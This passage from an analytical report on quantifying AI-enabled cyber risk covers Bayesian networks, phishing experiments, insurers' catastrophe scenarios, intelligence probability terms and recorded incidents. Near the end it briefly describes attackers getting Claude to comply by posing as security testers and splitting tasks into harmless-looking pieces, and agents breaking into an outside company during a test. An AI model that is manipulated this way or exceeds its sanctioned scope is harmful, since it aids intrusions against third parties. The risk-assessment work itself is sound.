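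The full method avoids much of this problem because assessors make an estimate at each step and record severity separately on a six-level scale. It uses broad bands of likelihood, since assessors have little data on new risks. The highest band runs from even odds to odds of 1 to 10. If three steps fall in that band, the product of their probabilities could range from 1 in 8 to about 1 in 1,300. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this imprecision to cover more risks, and require assessors to write down their evidence and assumptions.

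### How a Bayesian network works

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity propose a more flexible way to combine the steps. They want to improve the thresholds at which AI developers consider a risk intolerable. Most of the published thresholds they reviewed used undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant" and treated a model as either above or below a line. A few included numbers. For example, the AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold fall in an expert attacker's costs for finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

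A Bayesian network consists of variables, called nodes, and arrows between them. Each node has several possible states, whose probabilities add up to one. An arrow means that the state of one node, the parent, affects the probabilities of another node's states. The analyst chooses the nodes and arrows, then gives each node without a parent starting probabilities, called priors, and gives every other node a table of probabilities for each combination of its parents' states.

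Here is a small network with invented numbers. Attackers use AI to write half of their phishing messages. An AI-written message is convincing 80% of the time, and any other message 30% of the time. A company's filter lets through 20% of convincing messages and 10% of unconvincing ones. Employees open half of the convincing messages that reach them and 10% of the unconvincing ones.

An analyst can then use the network to reason from cause to effect or from effect to cause. Employees open 8.2% of attackers' AI-written messages and 3.7% of their other messages, or about 6% overall. If an employee has opened a phishing message, the chance that AI wrote it rises from 50% to 69%. Jackson and colleagues call this backward inference "diagnostic reasoning". The analyst can also change one probability at a time to see which affects the result most, or set several nodes to imagined future states.

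Multiplying averages gives the wrong answer even in this small example. The filter lets through 15.5% of all messages, and employees would open 32% of all messages if there were no filter. The product, 5%, underestimates the share of messages that pass the filter and are opened, because convincing messages are more likely to do both.

A node with five parents needs a table with 32 rows if each parent has two states, and 1,024 rows if each has four. SaferAI uses Bayesian networks to model nine attack scenarios, including the grid attack. Like some others, it keeps the tables manageable by reducing many steps to success or failure. Jackson and colleagues point out that this can leave out partial successes. If a criminal encrypts half of a hospital's computers, for example, neither state describes the result well.

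### How test results enter

A test result can help an assessor estimate a node's probability, but it can't be used directly as that probability. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a red team, a group that attacks a system to test it, which gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. They treat the result as partial evidence about whether an attacker would get past the filter, and ask the assessor to consider how closely the test matches the scenario. The assessor also has to allow for repeated attempts, since 30% is the chance of success on a single attempt.

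Jackson and colleagues suggest starting with experts' estimates and updating them with data. An expert's confidence can be expressed as a number of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert expects 20% of employees to click on a certain message and is as sure as if they had watched 20 people, 4 of whom clicked. If 44 of 100 people then click in a trial, the combined estimate is 48 out of 120, or 40%. This calculation gives a trial participant the same weight as an employee on a busy workday, and someone still has to decide whether that is reasonable. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method yet exists for turning test results into probabilities.

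They also claim that Bayesian networks work better with scarce data than Monte Carlo simulation, which they think typically needs established historical data. This overstates the difference, because Halstead and Righetti based a Monte Carlo simulation largely on judgement, and a Bayesian network built without data also depends on judgement. The network's advantage is instead that it shows which judgement belongs to which step, so new evidence can replace one estimate without changing the rest.

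### The phishing case study

Jackson and colleagues apply the idea to phishing, which researchers have measured more than most kinds of AI-enabled crime. The strongest evidence is about the messages. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, an AI system researched its targets and wrote to them automatically, and 54% of recipients clicked on the link. Human experts' messages had about the same click rate, while conventional phishing had a rate of 12%. A 2022 forecasting model predicted that AI would match human experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about its progress. An expert estimate based on the more cautious assumptions would have been outdated within about two years.

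There is also some evidence on automation. In 2023, researchers using a GPT-3.5 model took 29 seconds on average to produce a basic phishing website, although only 31% of attempts worked. The evidence on volume is harder to interpret. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. Almost half of that period came before ChatGPT, and causes unrelated to AI, such as the closure of Freenom, also affect the counts, so the two totals can't show how much of the growth AI caused.

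The table sets the measurements for several of the proposed nodes beside what an analyst would still have to judge.

| Node | What researchers can measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the message | Click rates in experiments | Whether employees at work behave like participants |
| Volume of AI-enabled phishing | Reported attacks | How much of the growth AI caused |
| Type of attacker | Cases that AI companies detect and report | How many attackers exist and how many would use AI |
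| Detection rate of defences | Accuracy of filters in tests | How many organisations use them, and how attackers respond |
| Speed at which defenders adapt | How often organisations update their filters | Whether the updates keep up with new attacks |

Jackson and colleagues treat countermeasures as nodes in the network rather than subtracting a fixed amount from the risk at the end, so a change in the attack can alter how well a defence works. For example, they propose measuring how much a filter's accuracy falls when AI has personalised the message. They also want to know how quickly defenders contain an attack, whether retraining helps employees, and what a defence costs to run.

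Some defences perform impressively in the laboratory. In the experiment by Heiding and colleagues, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages without flagging any genuine ones. If attackers sent 10,000 AI-written messages and every recipient had this filter, about 275 would get through, and at a click rate of 54%, about 150 people would click. If only half of the recipients had the filter, about 2,800 people would click. Improving the filter's detection rate to 99% would then prevent fewer than 50 of those clicks. In this example, the number of organisations that use a good filter matters much more than a small gain in its accuracy. Jackson and colleagues list the probability that organisations apply a defence properly as still to be assessed.

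Even the figure of 150 may be too low. It is based on the assumption that messages that get past the filter are no more convincing than the rest, but those messages may be the most likely to fool a person.

The illustrative network ends when an employee opens a malicious email. For a loss to follow, the employee still has to enter a password or run a file, and the attacker then has to use that access to reach something valuable without being stopped. A company that requires a second proof of identity at login might have many opened emails but few intrusions.

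Jackson and colleagues quote some figures about later steps without connecting them to the network. In a 2024 industry report, over 30% of successful phishing attacks led to a ransomware infection or the loss of data or intellectual property. The FBI received 193,407 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2024, with reported losses of just over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. We can't multiply these figures by the chance that someone opens an email, because the industry figure covers attacks that had already succeeded and the FBI figure covers people who chose to complain.

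The paper's sample threshold depends on whether AI helps attackers outpace defence, measured partly by how easily victims recover from an incident. A network that stops at an opened email can't show whether that threshold has been met, because it leaves out recovery. Extending it to losses would require nodes for the intrusion, its detection, the systems affected and the time until they work again, and the data for those nodes are harder to collect than click rates.

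### When one cause decides every step

If an attack has five independent steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds in 0.5⁵ of cases, or about 3%. If instead one hidden factor determines all five outcomes, so that the steps either all succeed or all fail, each step still succeeds half the time, but the whole attack succeeds 50% of the time. An analyst who had perfect data on every step but assumed the steps were independent would underestimate the attack's chance of success by a factor of 16.

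A capable AI agent, a system that carries out a long task by itself, could be such a factor. In a criminal group, one person may write good phishing messages while another writes poor malware, so success at one step is only weak evidence of success at the next. If the same agent does all the work, its ability affects every step. Removing its safeguards also affects every step, because an agent that stops refusing one task may stop refusing the rest. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2025 espionage campaign in which, according to Anthropic, AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

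In practice, success at one step will usually depend only partly on success at the others. Suppose half of all attackers have a strong agent, which succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and half have a weak one, which succeeds 5% of the time. The average success rate for each step is still 50%, but an attacker completes all five steps in about 39% of cases. An attacker who succeeds at the first step has a 95% chance of having the strong agent, and so about a 90% chance of succeeding at the next step. A company that detects an intruder who has completed the first step should therefore worry much more than it would if it relied on the 50% average.

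The conditional bars in the formula from Wisakanto and colleagues allow for dependence between steps. Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer if the analyst estimates each one given that all the earlier steps succeeded, but not if the analyst uses average success rates from separate tests of each step. A Bayesian network can show the dependence explicitly by including a node for the agent's ability, with an arrow to every step.

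AISI's tests provide some evidence of a shared cause. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This split would be very unlikely if every step had been an independent coin toss for both models. But ability varies across steps. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much weaker at evasion than at exploitation, so an attack could still fail when it has to stay hidden.

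Failures of different defences can also share a cause. A hospital with an underfunded IT department may install updates late, monitor its systems poorly and leave its backups untested. If an analyst multiplies the average failure rates of the three defences, hospitals in general will look safer than they are, because the failures cluster in the same hospitals.

Dependence has the opposite effect when one success out of several is enough. In the worm formula, for example, reliance on a shared exploit lowered the chance of any attack. Analysts therefore have to know whether the attacker needs all of the steps or only one before they raise an estimate to correct for dependence.

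### What the arrows assume

Drawing the chain makes some omissions easy to notice. In the phishing network, no path leads from an opened email to a financial loss. In Chin's diagram, one box stands for the whole attack. Readers can miss such gaps in prose, where a phrase like "which could lead to" may replace the missing steps, and cannot see them at all in a single probability.

But an arrow is only a claim that one thing affects another, and the claim may be wrong. The phishing network assumes that better writing makes a message more credible and therefore more dangerous. Herley argues that some scammers write implausible messages on purpose, which suggests that, for some frauds, better writing may attract people who later become suspicious and waste the scammer's time. The network would need to distinguish these frauds from attacks on companies, or the arrow would represent the wrong effect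 in some cases.

A missing arrow is also an assumption, and readers are less likely to notice it. If no path connects the quality of a company's filter with the quality of its backups, the network treats them as independent. In practice, the two may be related because the same budget pays for both.

Data can't always show which way an arrow should point. Suppose companies that receive more phishing also have better filters. Attackers may be sending more messages because the filters stop most of them, or the companies may have bought better filters because they received so many. A network with either arrow could fit the same figures, but the two networks would predict different effects from improving a filter. The influence may also run both ways over time. A standard Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so the analyst would need separate nodes for each period and many more probabilities.

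Jackson and colleagues propose several checks on a finished network. Experts can look for missing variables and compare the structure with known stages of attack. Analysts can also give the network only the information available before a known incident and see whether it predicts what happened. That test is worth doing, but it also needs to include periods without incidents, because a network that predicted an attack every month would get every known incident right.

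## Insurers' scenarios of large cyber losses

The claims an insurer pays depend on what happens after an email is opened, so its analysis has to cover those later steps. The insurer also has to know how many clients could claim at once. A white paper by the Cyber Industry Steering Group distinguishes losses that affect clients one at a time from correlated losses, in which one event produces many claims. Insurers can estimate the first kind from past claims.

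Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer will pay about $10 million in a typical year and very rarely more than $20 million. If every claim would come from the same flaw in software that all the clients use, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but the insurer might not survive the $1 billion year. Insurers have few past events of this kind, so they invent an attack and calculate what it would cost.

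### From exposed companies to insured losses

CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019) sets out such a calculation in detail. CyRiM was a research project at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, with funding from Lloyd's and four other companies in the insurance business. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which also worked on *Business Blackout*, built the scenario.

In the scenario, a criminal organisation hires six programmers to write a ransomware worm. The worm arrives in an email that appears to come from the payroll department of the recipient's company. When one employee opens the attachment, the worm encrypts files across the company's network and forwards the email to every contact it finds. Within 24 hours it has encrypted the data on nearly 30 million devices, and the criminals demand $700 for each.

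To estimate the cost, the Cambridge researchers counted the companies in four regions by size and sector, leaving out public bodies and companies with fewer than 20 employees. They then set the share of each group that the worm would infect, using records of malware from 1988 to 2018 and interviews with experts. For each infected company, they estimated how many devices the worm would reach and how much revenue the company would lose per day, for up to 30 days.

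This gives most of the direct loss, which is what the infected companies themselves lose. The rest is ransoms and clean-up, at about $350 per device. The indirect loss is the revenue that companies lose because their suppliers or customers are in trouble. The researchers estimated it from tables of how much each industry buys from the others. The insured loss is the part of the total that insurance covers.

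In a small example of the calculation, the worm infects 600 of 10,000 medium-sized retailers, which is the 6% rate in the mildest Bashe variant. The remaining numbers are invented. If each infected retailer loses $20,000 a day for ten days, the direct loss is $120 million. If other companies lose 44 cents for each dollar of direct loss, the indirect loss is $53 million. If 30% of the infected retailers have a policy that pays everything above the first $50,000, insurers pay $27 million, or 16% of the total loss. A 20-day outage would double the total loss but more than double the insurers' payments, to $63 million, because each insured retailer would still bear only the first $50,000.

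CyRiM published three variants.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices that the worm can attack | 43.1% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| What it does | Encrypts files | Encrypts files | Encrypts files and wipes backups |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Direct loss | $59 billion | $110 billion | $133 billion |
| Indirect loss | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
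| Total loss | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

The total economic loss rises almost in proportion to the number of infected companies, at about $340,000 per company in S1, $317,000 in S2 and $315,000 in X1. Wiping the backups in X1 therefore seems to add nothing to the average loss, although in the hospital example backups determined whether the outage was short or long. A change in the mix of infected companies could hide some effect, but X1 probably understates the harm of losing backups. CyRiM does count the lost data when it calculates insurance claims.

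The story is also more extreme than the model behind it. The worm in the story encrypts every computer on a company's network within minutes, but in the model, 58% of infected companies in even the most vulnerable sectors have fewer than 30% of their devices infected.

The estimate of indirect loss could be much too low. It is 44% of the direct loss in S1, whereas the Crosignani study found that the customers of NotPetya's victims lost about four times as much as the victims. At that ratio, the indirect loss in S1 would be over $200 billion. NotPetya may be a poor guide, though, because its victims included a few very large companies on which many others relied. When a worm infects 250,000 companies, many of the victims' customers are victims too, and revenue they have already lost directly can't be counted again as an indirect loss.

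Insurers would pay between $10 billion and $27 billion, or 12% to 14% of the total, because many companies have no cyber insurance and policies have limits. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the calculation used limits of $500,000 to $200 million. Even the low estimate exceeds the $6.4 billion in premiums that insurers worldwide expected to collect for explicit cyber cover in 2019. Some claims would also fall on ordinary business policies that neither mention cyberattacks nor exclude them, so insurers may have covered some cyber risk without pricing it.

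CyRiM gives no annual probability for any variant and calls the scenario a stress test, not a prediction. An insurer can use the scenario to check whether it could pay the claims, but not to calculate a fair premium.

### Trillions over five years

Lloyd's (2023) estimated that an attack on a major payments system would reduce world GDP by a total of $3.5 trillion over five years. This is the probability-weighted average of three scenarios that Lloyd's and the Cambridge researchers modelled, with losses from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The average is much closer to the lower figure because the mildest scenario has 84% of the total probability.

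The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so $3.5 trillion is about 0.7% of five years' output. Dividing the loss by five doesn't give a realistic annual figure, because the damage comes early. In *Counting the economic cost*, Lloyd's expects the worst shock in the first year and a full recovery by the third. It puts the loss in the mildest case at $2.3 trillion. The $3.5 trillion figure can't be compared directly with the Bashe total, which is mostly company revenue lost during outages of up to 30 days.

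The period that the probabilities cover is less clear. Lloyd's gives the three severities chances of 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12% "in the next five years", but also calls them 1-in-30-year, 1-in-200-year and 1-in-1,000-year events. A 1-in-30-year event has a chance of about 3.3% in each year. If the percentages are annual, the chance of an attack of any of the three severities within five years is about 18%. If they cover all five years, it is about 4%. The expected loss of $140 billion, which is the sum of each severity's loss multiplied by its probability, is likewise either an annual or a five-year figure.

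Lloyd's acknowledges that it had few precedents and that its estimates will change. It also says the attack would be hard to carry out, because most payments companies run their own software, with few components in common, and keep consumer payments, data storage and lending between banks separate. An attack would have to be "extremely sophisticated" to spread across these systems. A chance of 1 in 30 a year seems high given these barriers. The scenario gives much better support for the consequences of a successful attack than for its likelihood.

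Insurers have a commercial interest in such numbers. More than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premiums pass through the Lloyd's market, and the announcement contrasts the potential losses with the small amount of insurance that businesses buy. An insurer that exaggerates its own possible claims has to set aside more capital, so it has a reason to estimate insured losses carefully. But it can exaggerate the loss to the whole economy without setting aside more capital, and doing so may bring in customers.

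### Which inputs AI could change

Models of insured loss have separate inputs for how often attacks happen, how many companies each attack affects and how much it costs those companies. AI could change any of the three, and Guy Carpenter's *Outlook on AI-Driven Systemic Risks and Opportunities* (2024) considers each in turn. Guy Carpenter, which arranges reinsurance (insurance for insurers), wrote the study with CyberCube, which supplies risk models to over 100 insurance institutions. Both companies profit when insurers worry about large losses.

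| Input | What AI is supposed to change | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency, how often events happen | Better phishing in greater volume and faster discovery of flaws, so more small events grow large | Threat reports and demonstrations |
| Footprint, which companies an event affects | Cheaper attacks on more targets and faster spread inside networks | Mostly the writers' expectations |
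| Severity, what each company loses | More time inside a network before detection and better selection of data to steal | Laboratory research and prototypes, such as BlackMamba, a program that rewrites part of its own code |

A prototype is evidence that a method can work, but not that attackers use it or that it raises losses. The study gives no revised loss figures. Guy Carpenter mainly predicts a wider spread of outcomes, in which companies that use AI for defence reduce their risk while poorly prepared companies suffer more successful attacks. It warns that models that leave out defensive AI may overstate the danger.

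Guy Carpenter then considers how AI might have changed two real attacks. One involved Ryuk, ransomware that criminals used against large organisations in 2018 and 2019, with ransom demands of up to $12.5 million. Guy Carpenter suggests that malware able to rewrite itself could have stayed hidden for longer and done more damage. But it notes that malware that contacts an outside AI model for new code may be easier to detect, so AI could have made the attacks more or less severe.

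The other is the 2017 theft of personal data from the credit bureau Equifax. The thieves ran about 9,000 database queries, and only 265 returned personal information. Guy Carpenter argues that AI would have searched more precisely and taken much more. Even without AI, the thieves took data on almost half of all Americans, so a better search of the same databases might mainly have saved them time. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?* (2026), the breach cost Equifax $221.5 million in the short term, $575–700 million in legal settlements and at least $1 billion in court-ordered security improvements. An AI system that let the thieves steal from several credit bureaus at once could have multiplied those costs, so footprint is the more important input in this case.

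### After Claude Mythos

CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) considers how far insurers' results could differ from their plans before the insurers can change their prices. It measures results by the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. CyberCube's model gives a 25% chance that the ratio will end a year at least 10 percentage points above plan, a 10% chance of at least 20 points, and a chance in the low single digits of at least 30 points. An insurer that collects $100 million in premiums and expects to pay $50 million in claims would pay $80 million if the ratio ended 30 points above plan.

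These probabilities come from the model's existing settings, so they don't measure the effect of Mythos. CyberCube presents them as assumptions that insurers have reason to review because of Mythos. It reports that loss ratios in the US industry rose by 30 points in 2019, when ready-made ransomware services spread rapidly and a serious Windows flaw became known. An event with a 2% annual chance should happen only about once in 50 years, and the cyber insurance market is young, so one such year gives some reason to doubt the estimate but doesn't prove it wrong.

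CyberCube's catastrophe model has a setting for periods when attacks are easier to launch or attackers are less restrained. The company thinks both may now be true, which would raise the model's frequency input. An article from the Casualty Actuarial Society suggests that actuaries reconsider their frequency assumptions, particularly where many clients depend on one cloud provider. Trevor Jones of the consultancy West Monroe expects the number of claims to rise before their size does, according to Insurance Business' *How Anthropic’s Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears*. He bases this on the growing number of known flaws, not on claims data.

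The severity input may change for a different reason. Artemis quotes CyberCube's view that the size of a business-interruption loss may come to depend more on a company's ability to recover than on its preventive measures. This would happen if attacks did their damage before anyone could contain them. An insurer whose model rates clients mostly by their preventive measures would then charge some of them the wrong price.

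AI companies are also suppliers, and their failures could cause losses at many clients at once. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, therefore separates AI as a method of attack from AI as a "single point of failure". If thousands of companies rely on one model, an outage or a faulty update could interrupt them all without any attacker. Insurers can often see from outside that a company uses a certain model, but not how the company uses it. A company that drafts advertisements with the model may hardly notice an outage, while one that processes orders with it may have to close. Insurers don't yet have the exposure data needed to estimate such a loss.

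Insurers' exposure can grow even if attackers become no more capable. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* (2026) reports that competition has led some insurers to cover more losses from failures at a client's suppliers, while prices keep falling. With this broader coverage, the same outage at a cloud company would produce more claims.

Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, focus on what an attack costs the attacker. They are staff of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and have less commercial interest in the subject than insurers do. They estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the small units of text for which AI companies charge. This would cost $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos, about a fifth as much with several other leading models, and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest.

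Those prices are per attempt, however. Mythos completed AISI's simulated company network in 3 of its first 10 attempts, so at Aldasoro and colleagues' prices each success would cost about $17,000–$33,000. A model that costs $100 per attempt is cheaper per success only if it succeeds at least once in every few hundred attempts. The estimate is good evidence that the price of computing no longer keeps many attackers out, but it doesn't show how many will succeed.

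Aldasoro and colleagues also report that the number of newly published critical flaws rose from about 10 a day in 2022–2025 to almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026, and that Firefox's monthly security fixes increased sixfold after the Mythos announcement. It is hard to tell from these counts whether the risk has risen, because they also depend on how many people are looking for flaws, and defenders may have repaired many of the flaws before attackers could use them.

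They argue that the economics may favour attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time while an attacker needs only one way in. They want regulators to help financial institutions design extreme scenarios with AI-enabled attack paths, and to rehearse attacks that arrive through a supplier's software and leave less time to respond. Their work bears on the likelihood of an attack, but they do not estimate the resulting loss.

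### Who bears the loss

A dollar total gives little information about who bears the loss. In the Bashe model, the largest companies have over 1,500 times the daily revenue of small ones, so they largely determine the total. Europe has more infected companies than the US, but its loss is about a third lower because more of those companies are small. In S1, retail loses the most ($15 billion), followed by healthcare ($10 billion) and manufacturing ($9 billion).

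CSIS expects small and foreign companies to suffer most from AI-enabled attacks. Criminals who want large ransoms prefer rich victims, but rich companies can afford good security, and access to Mythos has gone mainly to large multinationals. Smaller companies may lack access to the best defensive models, or the money for the computing power and staff to use them. A serious attack could bankrupt a small company. If many small competitors close or never start, large companies gain market share, and customers may pay higher prices for years.

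This argument is plausible, but it is based on access and resources rather than measured losses. Small companies also use software and cloud services from the large companies that have Mythos, so they benefit from some of the repairs without using the model themselves. They benefit less if they run old software or don't install updates. CSIS suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties could scan smaller companies' systems.

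The law also affects who pays. Customers and public bodies usually sue the company that lost the data, as they did with Equifax. CSIS notes that it is unsettled whether the makers of insecure software, or of the AI model an attacker used, could also be liable. Such liability wouldn't reduce the damage at first, but it could shift the cost to companies that can prevent the next attack, and the claims would go to different insurers.

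### Why the two ends don't simply join

Insurers' models cover much of what capability tests leave out, including the number of companies at risk, the length of the outage and the losses of suppliers and customers. But they assume that a capable attacker exists and that the attack succeeds. Combining the probability of an attack from one study with the damage from another works only if both studies describe the same attack.

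AISI's tests and the Bashe scenario involve different kinds of attack. In AISI's Zero Energy test, an AI model took over one company's network at a median cost of $168. In Bashe, one worm infects 250,000 companies within a day. Running the AI model once against each of that many companies would cost about $42 million, more than four times the budget of an OC4 state operation, and would infect them all only if every run succeeded. The first few thousand attacks would also warn the other companies. Multiplying a model's success rate on Zero Energy by Bashe's $85 billion loss therefore would not give the expected loss from any attack the model has carried out.

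Halstead and Righetti check their figure of about $100 billion against the Bashe losses. The two totals are similar, but this is weak support for either because the scenarios differ in how the worm spreads and which victims they count. Halstead and Righetti's worm has an elite exploit and needs no action by the victim. The Bashe worm enters a company only when someone opens an attachment, so its infection rates partly reflect how often employees make that mistake. An elite exploit might infect many more companies, or far fewer if most had already installed the right update. Bashe also leaves out public hospitals, which were among WannaCry's main victims.

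Borrowed loss estimates also depend on assumptions about defence. The Bashe infection rates come from malware that spread before 2019, when neither attackers nor defenders had today's AI systems. An analyst who keeps those rates but raises the probability of an attack because of AI has assumed that AI makes attacks more frequent but does not change their size. Switching from S1 to X1 to represent a stronger attacker would change more than the attacker, because X1 also assumes that employees are easier to deceive.

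To connect the two kinds of study, an analyst would have to rerun the loss model for the attack that the AI system makes possible. For attacks like those on Zero Energy, the analyst would need to estimate how many companies a criminal group could attack before defenders reacted, which ones it would choose, and how long each would be unable to operate. The Bashe average of about $340,000 per company would be a poor starting point, because a group that picks its targets would choose richer companies than a worm that spreads to whoever opens the email.

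## Intelligence assessments and recorded incidents

Insurers use hypothetical attacks because few real ones have been large enough to learn from. Government analysts can draw on secret intelligence as well as the public record, which since late 2025 has included attacks in which AI carried out much of the work. Intelligence assessments and recorded incidents are both useful checks on the scenarios, but they are better evidence of how attacks begin than of the losses they cause.

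### What "highly likely" means

*Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), examines how attackers use AI now and projects the threat to 2028. The NCSC's analysts combine classified intelligence with industry, academic and public material, so outsiders can't check all of their evidence. The NCSC published the assessment in November with its annual review. The judgement that drew most attention, according to Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028*, is that AI-powered malware is "highly likely" to feature in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical national infrastructure by 2028.

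For British intelligence analysts, each of these terms stands for a fixed range of probabilities, set out in a shared "probability yardstick" from the Professional Heads of Intelligence Assessment.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
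| Almost certain | 95–100% |

These differences are easily lost when others retell a judgement. *NCSC Annual Review*, by the industry body techUK, says AI-powered malware will "likely" be used in such an attack, which lowers the claim from 80–90% to 55–75%. The headline of the agency's own press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), states without any likelihood term that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Retellings can also change who the attackers are. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* reports that the judgement concerns financially motivated hackers, but ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) predicts repeated AI-powered attacks on infrastructure, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states.

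The deadline is also ambiguous. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, a probability of 80–90% is equivalent to a chance of roughly 50–65% in any twelve months. If it means by the start of 2028, the twelve-month chance is about 75–86%.

Even a probability of 90% would reveal little about uplift, because criminals already attack infrastructure with ransomware and a single case involving AI would make the judgement true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals carry out 20 such attacks in the period and that each has an 8% chance of involving AI-powered malware. The chance of at least one such case is then 81%, yet all 20 attacks might have happened without AI and done the same damage. The term "AI-powered malware" is also broad, since it could cover both a program that an AI model helped to write and one that queries a model while it runs.

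### The links behind the judgement

The NCSC gives reasons for several links in the chain. On capability and execution, Eastern Eye reports the NCSC's view that AI can help attackers identify targets, find weaknesses in networks and write malicious code. On access, the NCSC judged in May 2025 that the spread of AI-enabled tools was highly likely to enable more state and non-state actors to break into systems. On actors, the NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

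The fullest explanation concerns defence. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames organisations for keeping obsolete systems running, postponing upgrades, granting unnecessary access and failing to install monitoring. He argues that AI lets attackers find and exploit these old weaknesses on a scale that used to be impossible, but hasn't created new ways to attack. On his account, many organisations were safe only because nobody had the time to look for their weaknesses.

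If he is right, most of the additional victims from AI should be those whose defences were already poor. techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports a related NCSC judgement that well-resourced organisations will gain most from defensive AI, while those with old technology will fall behind and become more attractive targets. A scenario that gives every company the same average level of defence would miss this effect.

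A second judgement covers a larger event. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC thought in June 2026 that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. "Likely" is one step below "highly likely" on the yardstick, which makes sense because exploitation at scale requires much more than one ransomware attack. The June judgement is more useful than the first for estimating harm.

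Neither judgement includes an estimate of damage. Horne warns that leaders who fail to act may have to explain why essential services stopped, food was unavailable and businesses collapsed. These are possible consequences of an attack, and the 80–90% estimate doesn't apply to them. The malware could be used in an attack that a hospital contains within an hour. Part of the NCSC's job is also to persuade organisations to improve their security, so it has a reason to describe the consequences vividly.

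### A roundtable without a model

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a discussion among more than 50 people from government, industry, universities and policy institutes. The Federation held the discussion in Washington in July 2025 with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and funded the event. Participants broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". Attackers had little reason to build new tools because phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws still worked, and one participant remarked that criminals make plenty of money without AI.

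The participants didn't estimate probabilities or losses, and the Federation reports their views with phrases such as "several experts", so readers can't tell how many participants held each view. The discussion does provide reasons, especially for the actors and defence links. For example, participants thought companies underinvest in security because each bears the full cost of its own protection while others share the benefit. Halstead and Righetti's worm formula can't include this kind of explanation, although underinvestment affects how many machines would be vulnerable.

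Some participants also expected defenders to use AI to find and repair flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, which would push attackers towards deceiving people. Sixteen months later, Horne warned instead that attackers would exploit old flaws in great numbers. Both predictions could be right for different organisations. A company that repairs its software within days may mainly face impersonation, while a hospital with obsolete equipment may be unable to repair it.

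The discussion quickly became outdated. Participants noted that AI agents could complete software tasks of about an hour with 50% reliability, and the Federation added before publication that this had already improved. Participants also said that agents had got around safeguards only in controlled experiments, not in real cyber incidents. That was a fair description of the evidence in July 2025, but it was no longer true a year later.

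### How far the attacks went

Four incidents from the following period reached different points on the chain.

| Incident | Attacker | Role of AI | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported November 2025 | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Did 80–90% of the tactical work | Theft of data from a few of about 30 targets |
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | A person or group using Claude | Assisted the attack | No breach of the operational controls |
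| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's agents during a test | Carried out the attack | Break-in at an outside company |
| Supermarket refrigeration, autumn 2026 | Hackers | None shown to be necessary | Spoiled food |

Anthropic described the first case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Anthropic's model, Claude, to study the targets, find weaknesses, collect passwords and sort stolen data. They got it to comply by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests and by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless alone. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Anthropic noticed the activity in September 2025, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

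The campaign therefore covered capability, access, actors and most of execution. Its execution was flawed because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as secret, and the attackers had to check its claims. The damage is hard to assess because Anthropic didn't name the victims and stolen secrets have no obvious price.

The case is weaker evidence that AI lets less skilled people do what only states could do before. In a paper for the Federation's roundtable, Oliver Stephenson uses Google DeepMind's distinction between "capability uplift", which lowers the skill an attack requires, and "throughput uplift", which lets attackers do more in less time. A state-backed group could presumably have broken into these organisations without AI, so it gained mostly throughput. An analyst who used the case to raise estimates of lone hackers' abilities would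 instead be making a claim about capability uplift.

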